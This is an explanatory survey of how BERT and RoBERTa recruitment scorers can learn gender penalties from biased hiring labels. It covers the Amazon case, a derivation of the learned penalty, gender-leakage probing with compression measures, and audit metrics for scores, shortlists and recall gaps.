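# Gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa recruitment classifiers: whether they reproduce it from hiring data, and how to measure it

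## How BERT and RoBERTa score candidates, and what reproducing bias means

BERT and RoBERTa are language models that turn text into a list of numbers. An employer or recruitment vendor can add a scoring component to such a model, train it on recruiters' marks or decisions for past applicants, and use it to rank new ones. Those judgements may be biased against women. The question is whether a system trained on them also marks women down, even without a gender field, and how to tell.

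In the best-known case, Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to neutralise those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate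 in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin does not say what outcome the models predicted. The penalty may have come from past prejudiced decisions or from the scarcity of women among the résumés, and it is unclear from this case which. The case also did not involve BERT, which Google researchers published in the same month as the Reuters report, so separate evidence is needed to show whether newer text encoders behave the same way.

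### From application to shortlist

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a small scoring system. Each application consists of a short biography and seven numerical features covering areas such as education, experience and languages. Software splits the biography into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder (BERT or RoBERTa) then converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "captain" gets a different vector in a line about a rowing crew than in a line about an airline.

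A scorer needs one vector per applicant, so the next step is to pool the token vectors into a single vector, which is the text's representation. Peña and colleagues average all the token vectors. The other common choice is to keep only the vector of a special marker placed in front of the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed that marker to represent the whole passage in classification tasks.

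The representation then goes to a scoring head, a small network that turns it into a score or a class. In the system of Peña and colleagues, two layers of 300 and 20 units condense the representation, the seven numerical features are added, and an output layer produces a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the head until its outputs are close to the scores in the training data. In *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models*, Li, Fisher and colleagues (2020) instead sorted applicants into five classes, which were four grades of clinical research coordinator and "not qualified".

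Finally, the system ranks the candidates by score and passes the top of the list to a recruiter. A difference of a few hundredths of a point matters little except at the cut-off, where it decides who gets an interview.

Some systems match people to particular vacancies instead of giving them a general score. Lavi, Medentsiy and Graus (2021) built one, conSultantBERT, for the staffing company Randstad. It encodes the résumé and the vacancy text separately and scores the match by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction.

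Encoders are no longer the only models used to assess candidates. *ConFit v3* (2026) adds a large language model that re-orders the candidates an encoder has retrieved, and some employers may ask a chatbot whether to interview someone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited thirteen chatbot models and found that ten slightly favoured women, two showed no gap, and only the old GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Those models judged résumés from a prompt, without training on an employer's past decisions, so the result has little bearing on what an encoder learns from such decisions.

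### What BERT and RoBERTa learn before any hiring data

Both models acquire their general grasp of language in pre-training, before an employer is involved. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words in books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random. Of these, it replaces most with a blank marker, swaps some for random words and leaves the rest unchanged. The model has to recover the originals from the text on both sides. Because the originals include pronouns, this training favours vectors that carry clues to a person's gender, though no one intended it to. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

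The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A larger version has 340 million parameters. Peña and colleagues used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and a different training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and changed the following:

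- They used over 160 gigabytes of text, including news and web pages, where BERT had 16.
- They trained for longer and in much larger batches.
- They dropped the task of predicting whether passages follow each other.
- They chose fresh words to hide each time a passage came round.
- They enlarged the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 50,000.

None of this was aimed at gender, so the design gives no reason to expect RoBERTa to be more or less fair than BERT in recruitment.

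Both models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, but the résumés in Randstad's data averaged 2,500. Lavi and colleagues tried several ways of encoding documents sentence by sentence, but ended up cleaning each text and keeping its first 512 tokens, about a fifth of an average résumé. Li, Fisher and colleagues compared other methods on applications to Emory University. Trimming shortens every section in proportion to its length. Pruning deletes the most common words from any section that is too long. Chunking splits the résumé into pieces, encodes each one and adds up the results, so no text is lost. The choice of method affects accuracy. *CareerBERT* (2025), which matches résumés to occupations, got considerably better results on job advertisements when a classifier selected the relevant text than when the software cut the advertisements off at the limit.

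How a long résumé is cut should also affect gender bias, because it determines which signals of gender reach the encoder. If a résumé opens with the applicant's name and closes with her activities, keeping the first 512 tokens preserves her first name but may lose a mention of the women's chess club, while chunking preserves both. Experiments on short biographies avoid this problem, which makes them cleaner but less like a real screening system.

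### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

An engineer can build a classifier from a pre-trained encoder and past hiring decisions in two ways. The first is to freeze the encoder, so that the pre-trained weights of BERT or RoBERTa don't change and only the scoring head is trained on the hiring data. Devlin and colleagues call this the feature-based approach. The second is full fine-tuning, which trains both the encoder and the head on the hiring data.

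This difference matters a lot for the study of bias. A frozen encoder gives a biography the same representation regardless of the employer's records. If past assessors marked women down, the head can learn to use the traces of gender already in that representation, but it cannot add any. Fine-tuning on the employer's labels can change the representation itself, strengthening the traces of gender if they help to predict the labels, or weakening them if they do not.

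Lavi and colleagues got their best results for Randstad's matching model from a version that scores a pair by cosine similarity alone, with no trainable layer above the encoder. They point out that everything this version learns from recruiters must therefore go into the representation. Any bias it learns from the recruiters' decisions would go there too, although the study measured accuracy and not gender gaps.

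Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector of the opening marker is not a meaningful summary of a text until the model is fine-tuned. Averaging the token vectors, as Peña and colleagues do, is therefore more sensible for a frozen encoder.

Freezing the encoder reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. When Devlin and colleagues had BERT pick out names of people and places in news text, the best frozen version came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on a 100-point scale. The loss was larger in résumé matching. Lavi and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a suitable résumé–vacancy pair above an unsuitable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard classifier scored 0.70 on top of frozen BERT, slightly worse than the 0.72 it scored using weighted word counts, and 0.84 on top of fine-tuned BERT. A company with plenty of data therefore has a strong reason to fine-tune,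 so a finding about frozen encoders may not apply to the system it uses.

Published work often doesn't distinguish clearly between frozen and fine-tuned models. Peña and colleagues call their scorers "BERT-based" although training leaves BERT's weights unchanged, and *CareerBERT* uses the same term for models its creators fine-tuned. The only safe way to tell the difference is to check which weights changed during training in each study.

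### What hiring records contain

Whichever design an employer picks, the system learns from labels. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) lists the usual sources as recruiters' past actions, application outcomes, and labelled pairs of jobs and résumés. In practice, these labels are ratings, callbacks and hires.

Ratings come from people who read résumés and grade them. For the Emory data, two experienced recruiters and later a third reader graded batches of the same résumés and revised their guidelines after each batch. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose from 16 to 61 over five rounds, which is good for this kind of work. The increase also shows how much room there was for personal judgement before anyone wrote the rules down, and bias enters most easily when judgement is unstructured.

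Callbacks are easier to collect. Randstad's dataset has 274,407 résumé–vacancy pairs. In 126,679 of them, a recruiter had some contact with the applicant, such as a phone call or an interview, and the company counted these as matches. In another 109,724, a recruiter looked at the profile and rejected it. The remaining 38,004 are random pairings, added as further examples of mismatches. Most of these labels record what a recruiter did rather than how well the applicant would have done the job.

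Hires are closer to what an employer cares about, but there are few of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% on the résumé alone. Nobody knows how those applicants would have done at interview.

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024), a survey of the field, describes several ways such records can be biased. Assessors may give lower marks to equally qualified women, which is called label bias and is the main concern here. Women may be scarce in the data, or among the successful candidates, so the model has few examples of good female candidates to learn from. The employer may also choose a target that disadvantages women even if it is measured without bias. The survey's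 example is predicted length of service, since historical data may show shorter tenures for women. Deleting the gender field fixes none of these problems, because other features act as proxies for gender, as the names of women's colleges did at Amazon.

The gaps in the data, where outcomes exist only for people whom someone selected, have a less obvious effect. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analysed it mathematically. Their model deals with race, but the argument carries over. Suppose a manager hires a man when his expected productivity is at least *c*, and a woman only when hers is at least *c* + *τ*, where *τ* measures the prejudice. The result depends on what the employer trains the model to predict:

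| Training target | Applicants in the training data | Effect of a larger *τ* on women's predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the person | All | They fall |
| Productivity, counting everyone not hired as zero | All | They fall |
| Productivity | Only those hired | They rise |

The last row shows a seemingly paradoxical effect that Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The women who were hired had to meet a higher standard, partly on qualities that the manager noticed but the records omit. They therefore tend to perform better than hired men with the same recorded features, and the model predicts the same advantage for other women. Bias reversal requires that the manager had information missing from the data, that productivity was measured fairly, and that the model has access to group membership or to features that reveal it. If the productivity measure comes from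 a prejudiced supervisor's performance reviews, the second condition fails and label bias returns.

There is little evidence from hiring, but it too suggests that the direction of bias can't be assumed in advance. Li, Raymond and Bergman trained a model to predict which applicants a firm would hire if it interviewed them. Compared with the firm's own recruiters, the model would have interviewed a larger share of women but cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. This was a regression on applicants' characteristics at one company, not a text encoder. Still, it gives reason not to assume that every model trained on hiring data harms women, or that a model that is good for one group is good for all. Randstad's callbacks belong with the first row of the table, where the theory predicts that the model reproduces the bias.

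### Reproducing, amplifying and encoding

A model reproduces gender bias if it scores one gender lower than equally qualified candidates of the other because its training labels did. The candidates must be equally qualified because a difference in average scores might reflect a difference in experience. A model could also score women lower because of associations from pre-training or because its training data included too few women, but those problems need different remedies, so the definition covers only bias that comes from the labels. The cleanest way to isolate the labels' effect is to train the same system twice, on fair labels and on biased ones, and compare the results. Employers don't have a fair set of labels, so some researchers build synthetic candidates.

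Saying that a model amplifies bias is a stronger claim than saying that it reproduces it. Suppose past assessors scored women five points lower than equally qualified men. A model that also scores women about five points lower reproduces the bias, and one that scores them eight points lower amplifies it. A model that scores them two points lower partially reproduces the bias, and still harms those women. Mujtaba and Mahapatra cite a case of amplification in a related technology, where people had rated video clips for personality. The ratings were biased by gender and race, and models trained on them exaggerated the bias.

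Saying that a model encodes gender is a weaker claim than either. It means only that the model's representations contain enough information to predict whether an applicant is a man or a woman. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the representations. A model can encode gender and still score men and women alike if the head doesn't use the information, so a successful probe shows only that the model could discriminate. For example, Peña and colleagues froze their encoders, so the representations were identical for every scoring head. The heads trained on fair scores shortlisted men and women in nearly equal numbers, while those trained on biased scores did not.

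All of these comparisons require a gender label for each candidate, and the labels in the datasets are crude. Peña and colleagues code men as 0 and women as 1, and acknowledge in a footnote that more inclusive definitions are needed. The labels in Bias in Bios, a widely used collection of online biographies, are inferred from the pronouns in the text. Results from such data cover only people labelled as women or men, and don't show how these systems treat non-binary applicants.

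## How a model learns a penalty for women from biased labels

Suppose a company's assessors mark applications out of 100 and give every woman ten points fewer than an equally qualified man. The company deletes the gender field and trains a scorer to predict the marks. The scorer will still mark women down if the rest of the application indicates who is likely to be a woman, because this makes its predictions more accurate.

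### The derivation

Let *S* be a candidate's fair score, and let *Z* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the penalty is *d*, the biased label is

*Y* = *S* − *dZ*

The scorer sees only the application, *x*, which means the text and any numerical features. Training makes the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels as small as possible. For any given application, the prediction that achieves this is the average label of all candidates whose applications look like that one. Averaging *Y* over those candidates gives

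*f*(*x*) = E[*S* | *x*] − *d* · *q*(*x*)

Here E[*S* | *x*] is the expected fair score and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the candidate is a woman, both given the application. The probability appears because the average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the proportion of ones.

A model can learn the penalty without a gender field. If the labels take ten points off women's scores and the wording of an application makes it 90% likely that the candidate is a woman, the best prediction is the expected fair score minus nine points. A man whose application reads the same way also loses nine points, because the model can't distinguish him from those women. Peña and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their 2025 study, explaining that a model can use the gender information in biographies to learn the bias in the scores.

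The model learns this penalty through many small corrections. Suppose the head has learned that a certain degree and five years' experience are worth 70 points. Biographies that contain "she" and describe the same background have labels near 60, so the head keeps scoring them too high. Each correction shifts its weights to give a lower score to whatever features of the representation go with "she". The head learns that a professional certificate is worth three points in exactly the same way, and training cannot distinguish a legitimate pattern from an illegitimate one.

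With a frozen encoder, the head receives only the encoder's representation of the text, so *q* becomes the probability that the candidate is a woman given that representation. Because the encoder computes it from the text, the representation can't hold more information about gender than the text does, and may hold less.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every woman receives the same penalty. If assessors penalise women only in engineering, or if only some assessors penalise women, *d* is the average penalty among women with similar applications. The model may then learn a large penalty for engineers and none for nurses. The formula also assumes plenty of training data and a model flexible enough to represent the best predictor. A real scoring head may miss faint clues to gender and so learn less of the penalty.

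A scorer's best prediction depends on the error measure used to train it. In 2025 Peña and colleagues used the root of the mean squared error, which has the same minimum as the squared error when computed over all the data, so the best prediction is the average label of similar candidates. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained their scorers on absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median label.

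If the application determines the fair score almost exactly, similar candidates have one of two labels: the fair score for men, or the fair score minus *d* for women. The median is the more common label, so an application that is 51% likely to come from a woman loses the full ten points, and one that is 49% likely loses none. If the fair score instead varies randomly among similar candidates by much more than *d*, the median behaves roughly like the average, and the penalty again rises gradually with the probability that the applicant is a woman.

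Suppose the labels are yes/no decisions, and assessors invite a man to interview when his fair score is at least *c*, but a woman only when hers is at least *c* + *d*. Rambachan and Roth's model of a prejudiced manager uses the same kind of rule. A classifier trained on these decisions predicts the probability of an invitation. If gender gives no further information about the fair score once the application is known, the bias lowers that probability, compared with fair decisions, by *q*(*x*) times the chance that the candidate's fair score lies between *c* and *c* + *d*. Outstanding and hopeless candidates therefore lose almost nothing. The penalty falls mainly on women near the cut-off, and on men near the cut-off whose applications resemble theirs.

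### How much of the penalty survives

The derivation gives the penalty for each application. The biased labels lower each group's average prediction by *d* times that group's mean *q*, so calculating the average gap between men and women requires both means.

For any 0-or-1 variable such as *Z*, the difference between the two group means of *q* equals the covariance of *q* and *Z* divided by the variance of *Z*. And the covariance of *q* and *Z* is simply the variance of *q*, because *q* is the average of *Z* among candidates with the same application. Hence

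average learned gap = *d* · Var(*q*) / Var(*Z*)

The formula gives the gap that the biased labels add. If a model trained on fair scores would also predict different averages for men and women, the total gap includes that difference too. Subtracting the gap under fair labels from the gap under biased labels gives the part in the formula.

The ratio of variances is the share of the variation in gender that the application explains. If every application reveals gender with certainty, the ratio is 1 and the whole penalty remains in the predictions. If applications contain no information about gender, the ratio is 0 and everyone's prediction falls by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

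A simple case gives a feel for the numbers. Take a pool with equally many men and women, in which each application makes it either *p* or 1 − *p* likely that the candidate is a woman. Someone guessing gender from the applications would be right a fraction *p* of the time. The variance of *q* is (*p* − ½)², the variance of *Z* is ¼, and the surviving share is (2*p* − 1)². With a penalty of ten points, the results are as follows:

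| How often the application gives the right gender | Average points lost by women | Average points lost by men | Gap under squared error | Gap under absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 77% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The middle two columns are for squared error. About 96% of the penalty remains at 99% predictability, and about 29% remains at 77%. The absolute-error column assumes that the application determines the fair score exactly. In that column, the share remaining at 77% predictability is almost twice as large.

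These figures are idealised and not forecasts for any real system, partly because accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of the penalty survives. Suppose that 54% of applications reveal gender for certain and the other 46% give no clue. A guesser would again be right 77% of the time, but 54% of the penalty would survive under squared error, not 29%. For a balanced pool and a given accuracy, the simple case above gives the smallest possible share and this one gives the largest. At 99% accuracy the two limits are close, at 96% and 98%. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for text with the obvious signs of gender removed.

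The averages also don't show which applicants lose the most. When 77% of applications look typical of the applicant's gender and the model is trained with squared error, women whose applications look typical of women lose 7.7 points, while women whose applications look typical of men lose 2.3. The 23% of men whose applications look typical of women also lose 7.7 points.

### A test with photographs

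Peña and colleagues tested this mechanism in 2020, using photographs instead of the text used in later studies. They generated 24,000 synthetic candidates and computed fair scores from their qualifications. They then made a second set of scores by penalising women, and trained four small networks on 19,200 of the candidates. They compared the distributions of predicted scores for men and women among the remaining 4,800 using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

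| Training scores | Information about gender in the inputs | Gap between men's and women's predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gender field | None (KL divergence close to 0) |
| Biased | Gender field | KL divergence 0.452 |
| Biased | None | None (KL divergence close to 0) |
| Biased | Numbers computed from a photograph of the face | KL divergence about 0.171 |

Only the scorer in the last row resembles a text-based one. An existing network turned each photograph into 20 numbers. Its makers had trained it to recognise faces, not to classify gender, but the numbers contained enough information about gender for the scorer to reproduce part of the bias.

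The networks' errors on the 4,800 held-out candidates also fit this explanation. Among the networks trained on biased scores, the one given no clues to gender predicted the scores worst, the one given photographs did better, and the one given the gender field did best. In theory, if nothing else in the application accounts for the penalty, using the clues to gender lowers the average squared error by *d*² times the variance of *q*. A developer who picks the model with the lowest error on held-out biased labels will therefore tend to pick the one that discriminates most.

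The encouraging result in the third row depends on how the researchers built the data. They generated qualifications without regard to gender, so the remaining inputs contained no proxies for it. An employer can't assume this about real applications.

### Measuring gender leakage

The surviving share depends on how well gender can be predicted. The simplest measure of this is how often a probe, the small classifier described earlier, correctly predicts the gender of people who were not in its training data. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

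A probe's accuracy is easy to understand but can mislead, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of using information already in the encoder's representations. Voita and Titov (2020) showed this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they used a control task invented by Hewitt and Liang, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so a probe can only memorise the labels. On the model's lowest layer, the probe scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on the real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random labels better than grammar.

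Encoders with random weights cause a similar problem. Probes on the upper layers of a randomly initialised ELMo reached 95.7% accuracy on the real labels, compared with 97.8% for the trained version. The same could easily happen with gender, because even an untrained network turns "she" and "he" into different numbers, and a probe with enough examples can learn to tell them apart.

Voita and Titov's remedy is to measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels as well as how good the final predictions are. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Applied to gender, the version called online coding works like this:

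1. Alice divides the candidates into blocks of growing size. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and the later ones brought the total to 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%.
2. She sends the genders in the first block without any compression, at one bit each.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on the block that Bob now has. They end up with identical probes.
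4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct gender. If that probability was 0.99, the cost is about 0.014 bits; if it was 0.5, the cost is one bit; if it was 0.01, the cost is 6.6 bits.
5. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

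The total is the online code length. If *n* is the number of candidates, *K* the number of classes, *t*₁ the size of the first block, *yᵢ* the label of candidate *i* and *rᵢ* the representation, then

online code length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *rᵢ*)

The sum runs over all candidates after the first block, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Sending every label without a probe would take *n* log₂ *K* bits, which is the uniform code length. With two genders that is one bit per candidate. The measure that researchers report is the ratio

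compression = uniform code length / online code length

Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract. A value of 1 means that the probe saved no bits, and a value of 10 means that Alice needed a tenth of the bits. An encoder that represents gender clearly gets a high value because the probe learns to predict it from a few examples, so every later block takes few bits. If the probe has to memorise words one by one, the early blocks take many bits, which lowers compression even when the probe's final accuracy is excellent.

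On the ELMo layer where accuracy was higher for the random labels, the online code took 302,000 bits for them and 173,000 for the real labels, so code length ranked the two correctly. Voita and Titov also compared ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy ranked the labels wrongly in eight of the designs, and code length in none.

Compression has its own drawback, an unfamiliar scale. In the idealised pool described earlier, no probe could be expected to compress the labels more than about 12 times when they are 99% predictable, or more than 1.3 times when they are 77% predictable. The values also depend on the probe, the block sizes and the amount of data, so comparing them within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

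*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) applied the method to RoBERTa and the biographies in Bias in Bios. Compression was 10.12 for the pre-trained encoder and 5.61 for one with random weights. Pre-training therefore makes gender considerably easier to extract, though much of the information the probe uses is available without it. Fine-tuning on occupation labels lowered compression to 4.12.

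Some papers print the compression ratio inverted. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) define compression as online code length divided by uniform code length, which would be below 1 for any useful probe. But they report values such as 23.47 for the last layer of BERT-base, and interpret higher values as more gender information. Evidently, the values follow the usual definition and the printed formula is a mistake.

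Their results are useful because they cover every layer. In the pre-trained models they examined, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer, which a scoring head normally uses. They found lower values for RoBERTa than for BERT. They also conclude that larger models store more gender information, but their last-layer figures don't support this, since BERT-large scored 23.08, slightly below BERT-base.

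### Gender leakage in nine models

The most direct evidence on recruitment data comes from Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, who compared nine pre-trained models on FairCVdb, the set of 24,000 synthetic candidates. Two, fastText and GloVe, are older methods that give each word the same vector in every context. BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet are encoders similar to one another. The two models whose names begin with "all-" are encoders tuned to compare whole sentences, and the last two are commercial models from OpenAI. The researchers kept all nine frozen and trained a probe on 19,200 candidates. The probe then predicted the gender of the other 4,800, half of them women, first from the original biographies and then from versions without names, pronouns and titles.

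The two right-hand columns below contain values calculated from each accuracy with the idealised formula (2*p* − 1)², not measurements. They show how much of a constant penalty would remain under squared error in the simple case.

| Model | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, scrubbed text | Idealised share of penalty, original | Idealised share of penalty, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.985 | 0.745 | 94% | 24% |
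| GloVe | 0.976 | 0.757 | 91% | 26% |
| BERT | 0.990 | 0.774 | 96% | 30% |
| RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.768 | 88% | 29% |
| MPNet | 0.993 | 0.770 | 97% | 29% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.977 | 0.754 | 91% | 26% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.984 | 0.749 | 94% | 25% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.995 | 0.802 | 98% | 36% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.992 | 0.766 | 97% | 28% |

With the original text, every model gives gender away almost completely. This is hardly surprising for biographies full of "he" and "she".

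Scrubbing removes much of the leakage, but the probes still identify gender correctly about three times in four. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women in each occupational sector, so sector alone can't explain this, and the clues must lie in finer differences of wording or subject. In *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) also predicted gender from real résumés donated for research, with 70% accuracy overall and 73% using only the words about occupations.

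BERT leads RoBERTa by only 0.6 percentage points on scrubbed text, which is within the error expected from a test on 4,800 people. On the original text the gap is 2.1 points and probably real, but both encoders leak so much there that the difference matters little in practice. OpenAI's large model stands out on scrubbed text, at 80.2%. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys suggest that its longer and richer vectors may be the reason. If so, more capable encoders could make scrubbing less effective, although one model is weak evidence for a trend.

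GloVe and fastText only average fixed word vectors, yet their accuracy is within a few points of BERT's on both kinds of text. Most of the leakage therefore comes from which words a biography contains, not from subtler patterns that only BERT and its successors can detect.

The probes also differed in which gender they misclassified more often. On scrubbed text, the fastText probe correctly classified 80% of the men and 69% of the women, while the GloVe probe correctly classified 73% of the men and 79% of the women. For BERT and RoBERTa, the rates for men and women were within a percentage point of each other.

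Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured only accuracy, using a fairly powerful network as a probe that also saw the candidates' numerical features, so their results don't show how neatly each encoder organises gender. This matters less than it might seem for whether a scorer could exploit gender. A scoring head is also a small network trained on thousands of examples, so if a probe can work out gender from the words, a head may be able to as well. Compression is more informative when the employer has few past applications, because it reflects how many examples a head would need to use the clues.

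### Leakage without a biased score

The average learned gap equals the penalty in the labels multiplied by the share of the variation in gender that the application explains. A model can therefore learn a penalty in this way only if the labels contain one and the application leaks information about gender.

The first network in the photograph experiment is the clearest example. Gender was one of its inputs, so leakage was total, but it still scored men and women alike because its training scores were fair.

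Orgad and colleagues found something similar when they trained a head on frozen RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from real biographies. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the head was right about one gender than the other. The gaps summed to 3.09 over the 28 occupations, averaging about 11 percentage points. They then discarded biographies from the training set until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and trained a new head. The sum fell to 1.62, an average of about 6 points, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Both heads used the same encoder, with a compression of 10.12, so the improvement came entirely from the head. The occupation labels contained no deliberate penalty, so this experiment is a looser analogy to hiring than the synthetic one.

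Low probe accuracy does not prove that a classifier treats women fairly. A weak probe, or one trained on too few examples, can miss clues to gender that a scoring head would find. Even if the encoder's output contains no information about gender, the scorer may treat women unfairly for reasons unrelated to a penalty in the labels, such as a numerical feature that understates their experience.

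## Measuring gender gaps in scores, shortlists and errors

A probe shows whether a scoring head could use gender. To find out whether it does, an auditor needs to examine the scores, the shortlist drawn from them, and the mistakes in that shortlist. A scorer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

To compare the measures, suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and its model shortlists the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose also that someone knows who the best 100 candidates are, which no actual employer does, and that 50 are men and 50 are women.

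| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Among the truly best 100 | 50 | 50 |
| On the shortlist | 70 | 30 |
| On the shortlist and among the best | 44 | 27 |
| On the shortlist but not among the best | 26 | 3 |
| Among the best but left off | 6 | 23 |

These figures resemble those Peña and colleagues measured for a BERT-based scorer trained on biased scores. In the formulas below, *Z* is again 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, *L* is 1 for a candidate on the shortlist, and *B* is 1 for a candidate among the truly best.

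### Gaps in scores

The simplest measure is the difference between the average scores of men and women:

mean gap = E[*f*(*x*) | *Z* = 0] − E[*f*(*x*) | *Z* = 1]

The difference in mean scores has the same units as the scores, so it can be compared directly with the penalty *d* in the labels. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores makes systems with different scales comparable. Suppose the scores in the example follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each gender, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and men average 4.6 points more than women. The standardised gap is then 0.46, and men would get 69 or 70 of the 100 places.

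The mean gap uses every application, including the 900 that miss the shortlist, so chance affects it less than it affects the other measures. Here the mean gap is more than seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while the difference in shortlisting rates is about four times its standard error.

The mean gap doesn't show how scores are distributed, and recruiters care about the top end. Suppose men and women have the same average score, so the mean gap is zero, but the men's scores are spread 20% more widely. Women would then reach the top 10% at only 0.66 times the men's rate, and the top 2% at 0.39 times.

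The KL divergence does respond to differences in shape. To calculate it, an auditor divides the scores into bands and finds the share of men, *P*(*k*), and of women, *Q*(*k*), in each band *k*. Then

KL divergence = Σ *P*(*k*) ln[*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)]

where the sum runs over all the bands. For two normal curves with equal spread and means *δ* standard deviations apart, the divergence is *δ*²/2. A gap of 0.46 therefore gives about 0.11, and doubling the gap quadruples the divergence.

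A low divergence doesn't guarantee a balanced shortlist. In the case with equal averages and unequal spreads, the divergence is only 0.03 or 0.04, because most candidates are far from the top and the middle bands contribute most of the sum.

The divergence also has no sign, so it would be just as large if the model favoured women. It changes if the auditor swaps the roles of men and women, and it depends on the choice of bands. With only two bands, shortlisted and not shortlisted, the example gives 0.042 in one direction and 0.033 in the other. An auditor also can't convert a divergence into a shortlist without knowing the shape of the curves. Peña and colleagues' BERT-based scorer had a divergence of 0.31, almost three times what normal curves of equal spread would give for the same shortlist. The measure is most useful for comparing models within one study, where the data and the calculation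 stay the same.

### Shares of the shortlist

The selection-rate ratio compares the chances that men and women have of making the shortlist:

selection-rate ratio = P(*L* = 1 | *Z* = 1) / P(*L* = 1 | *Z* = 0)

When the model favours men, the ratio is the percentage of women on the shortlist divided by the percentage of men. If it favours women, the fraction is inverted so that the ratio never exceeds 1. In the example, 14% of men and 6% of women are on the shortlist, so the ratio is 0.43. A ratio of 1 means the model meets a criterion called statistical parity.

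This ratio is practical because an employer can calculate it from the shortlist and the applicants' genders alone, without judging who deserved a place.

The calculation must use rates, not head counts. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys divide the number of women in the top 100 by the number of men, which works because their test set has equal numbers of each. In a pool of 800 men and 200 women, a top 100 of 70 men and 30 women would mean that 8.75% of men and 15% of women were selected, so women would have the better chance even though they hold fewer places.

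A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the model is unfair, since the men in a pool may be better qualified. Peña and colleagues make this point, but explain that they can still rely on the ratio because the men and women in their synthetic dataset have equally good neutral scores, so a gap in selection rates can't come from a gap in qualifications.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model is fair, either. A company could shortlist the 50 best men and 50 randomly chosen women. The ratio would be 1, but the shortlist would include all of the 50 best men and only about five of the 50 best women.

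### Mistakes about the best candidates

Recall by gender would expose that company. For women it is

recall = P(*L* = 1 | *B* = 1, *Z* = 1)

and for men the same with *Z* = 0. The model in the example shortlists 44 of the 50 best men and 27 of the 50 best women, so recall is 88% and 54%. The TPR gap is 34 percentage points or, for papers that use a ratio, 0.61. Equal recall is the criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro named equality of opportunity, and Peña and colleagues use it alongside statistical parity.

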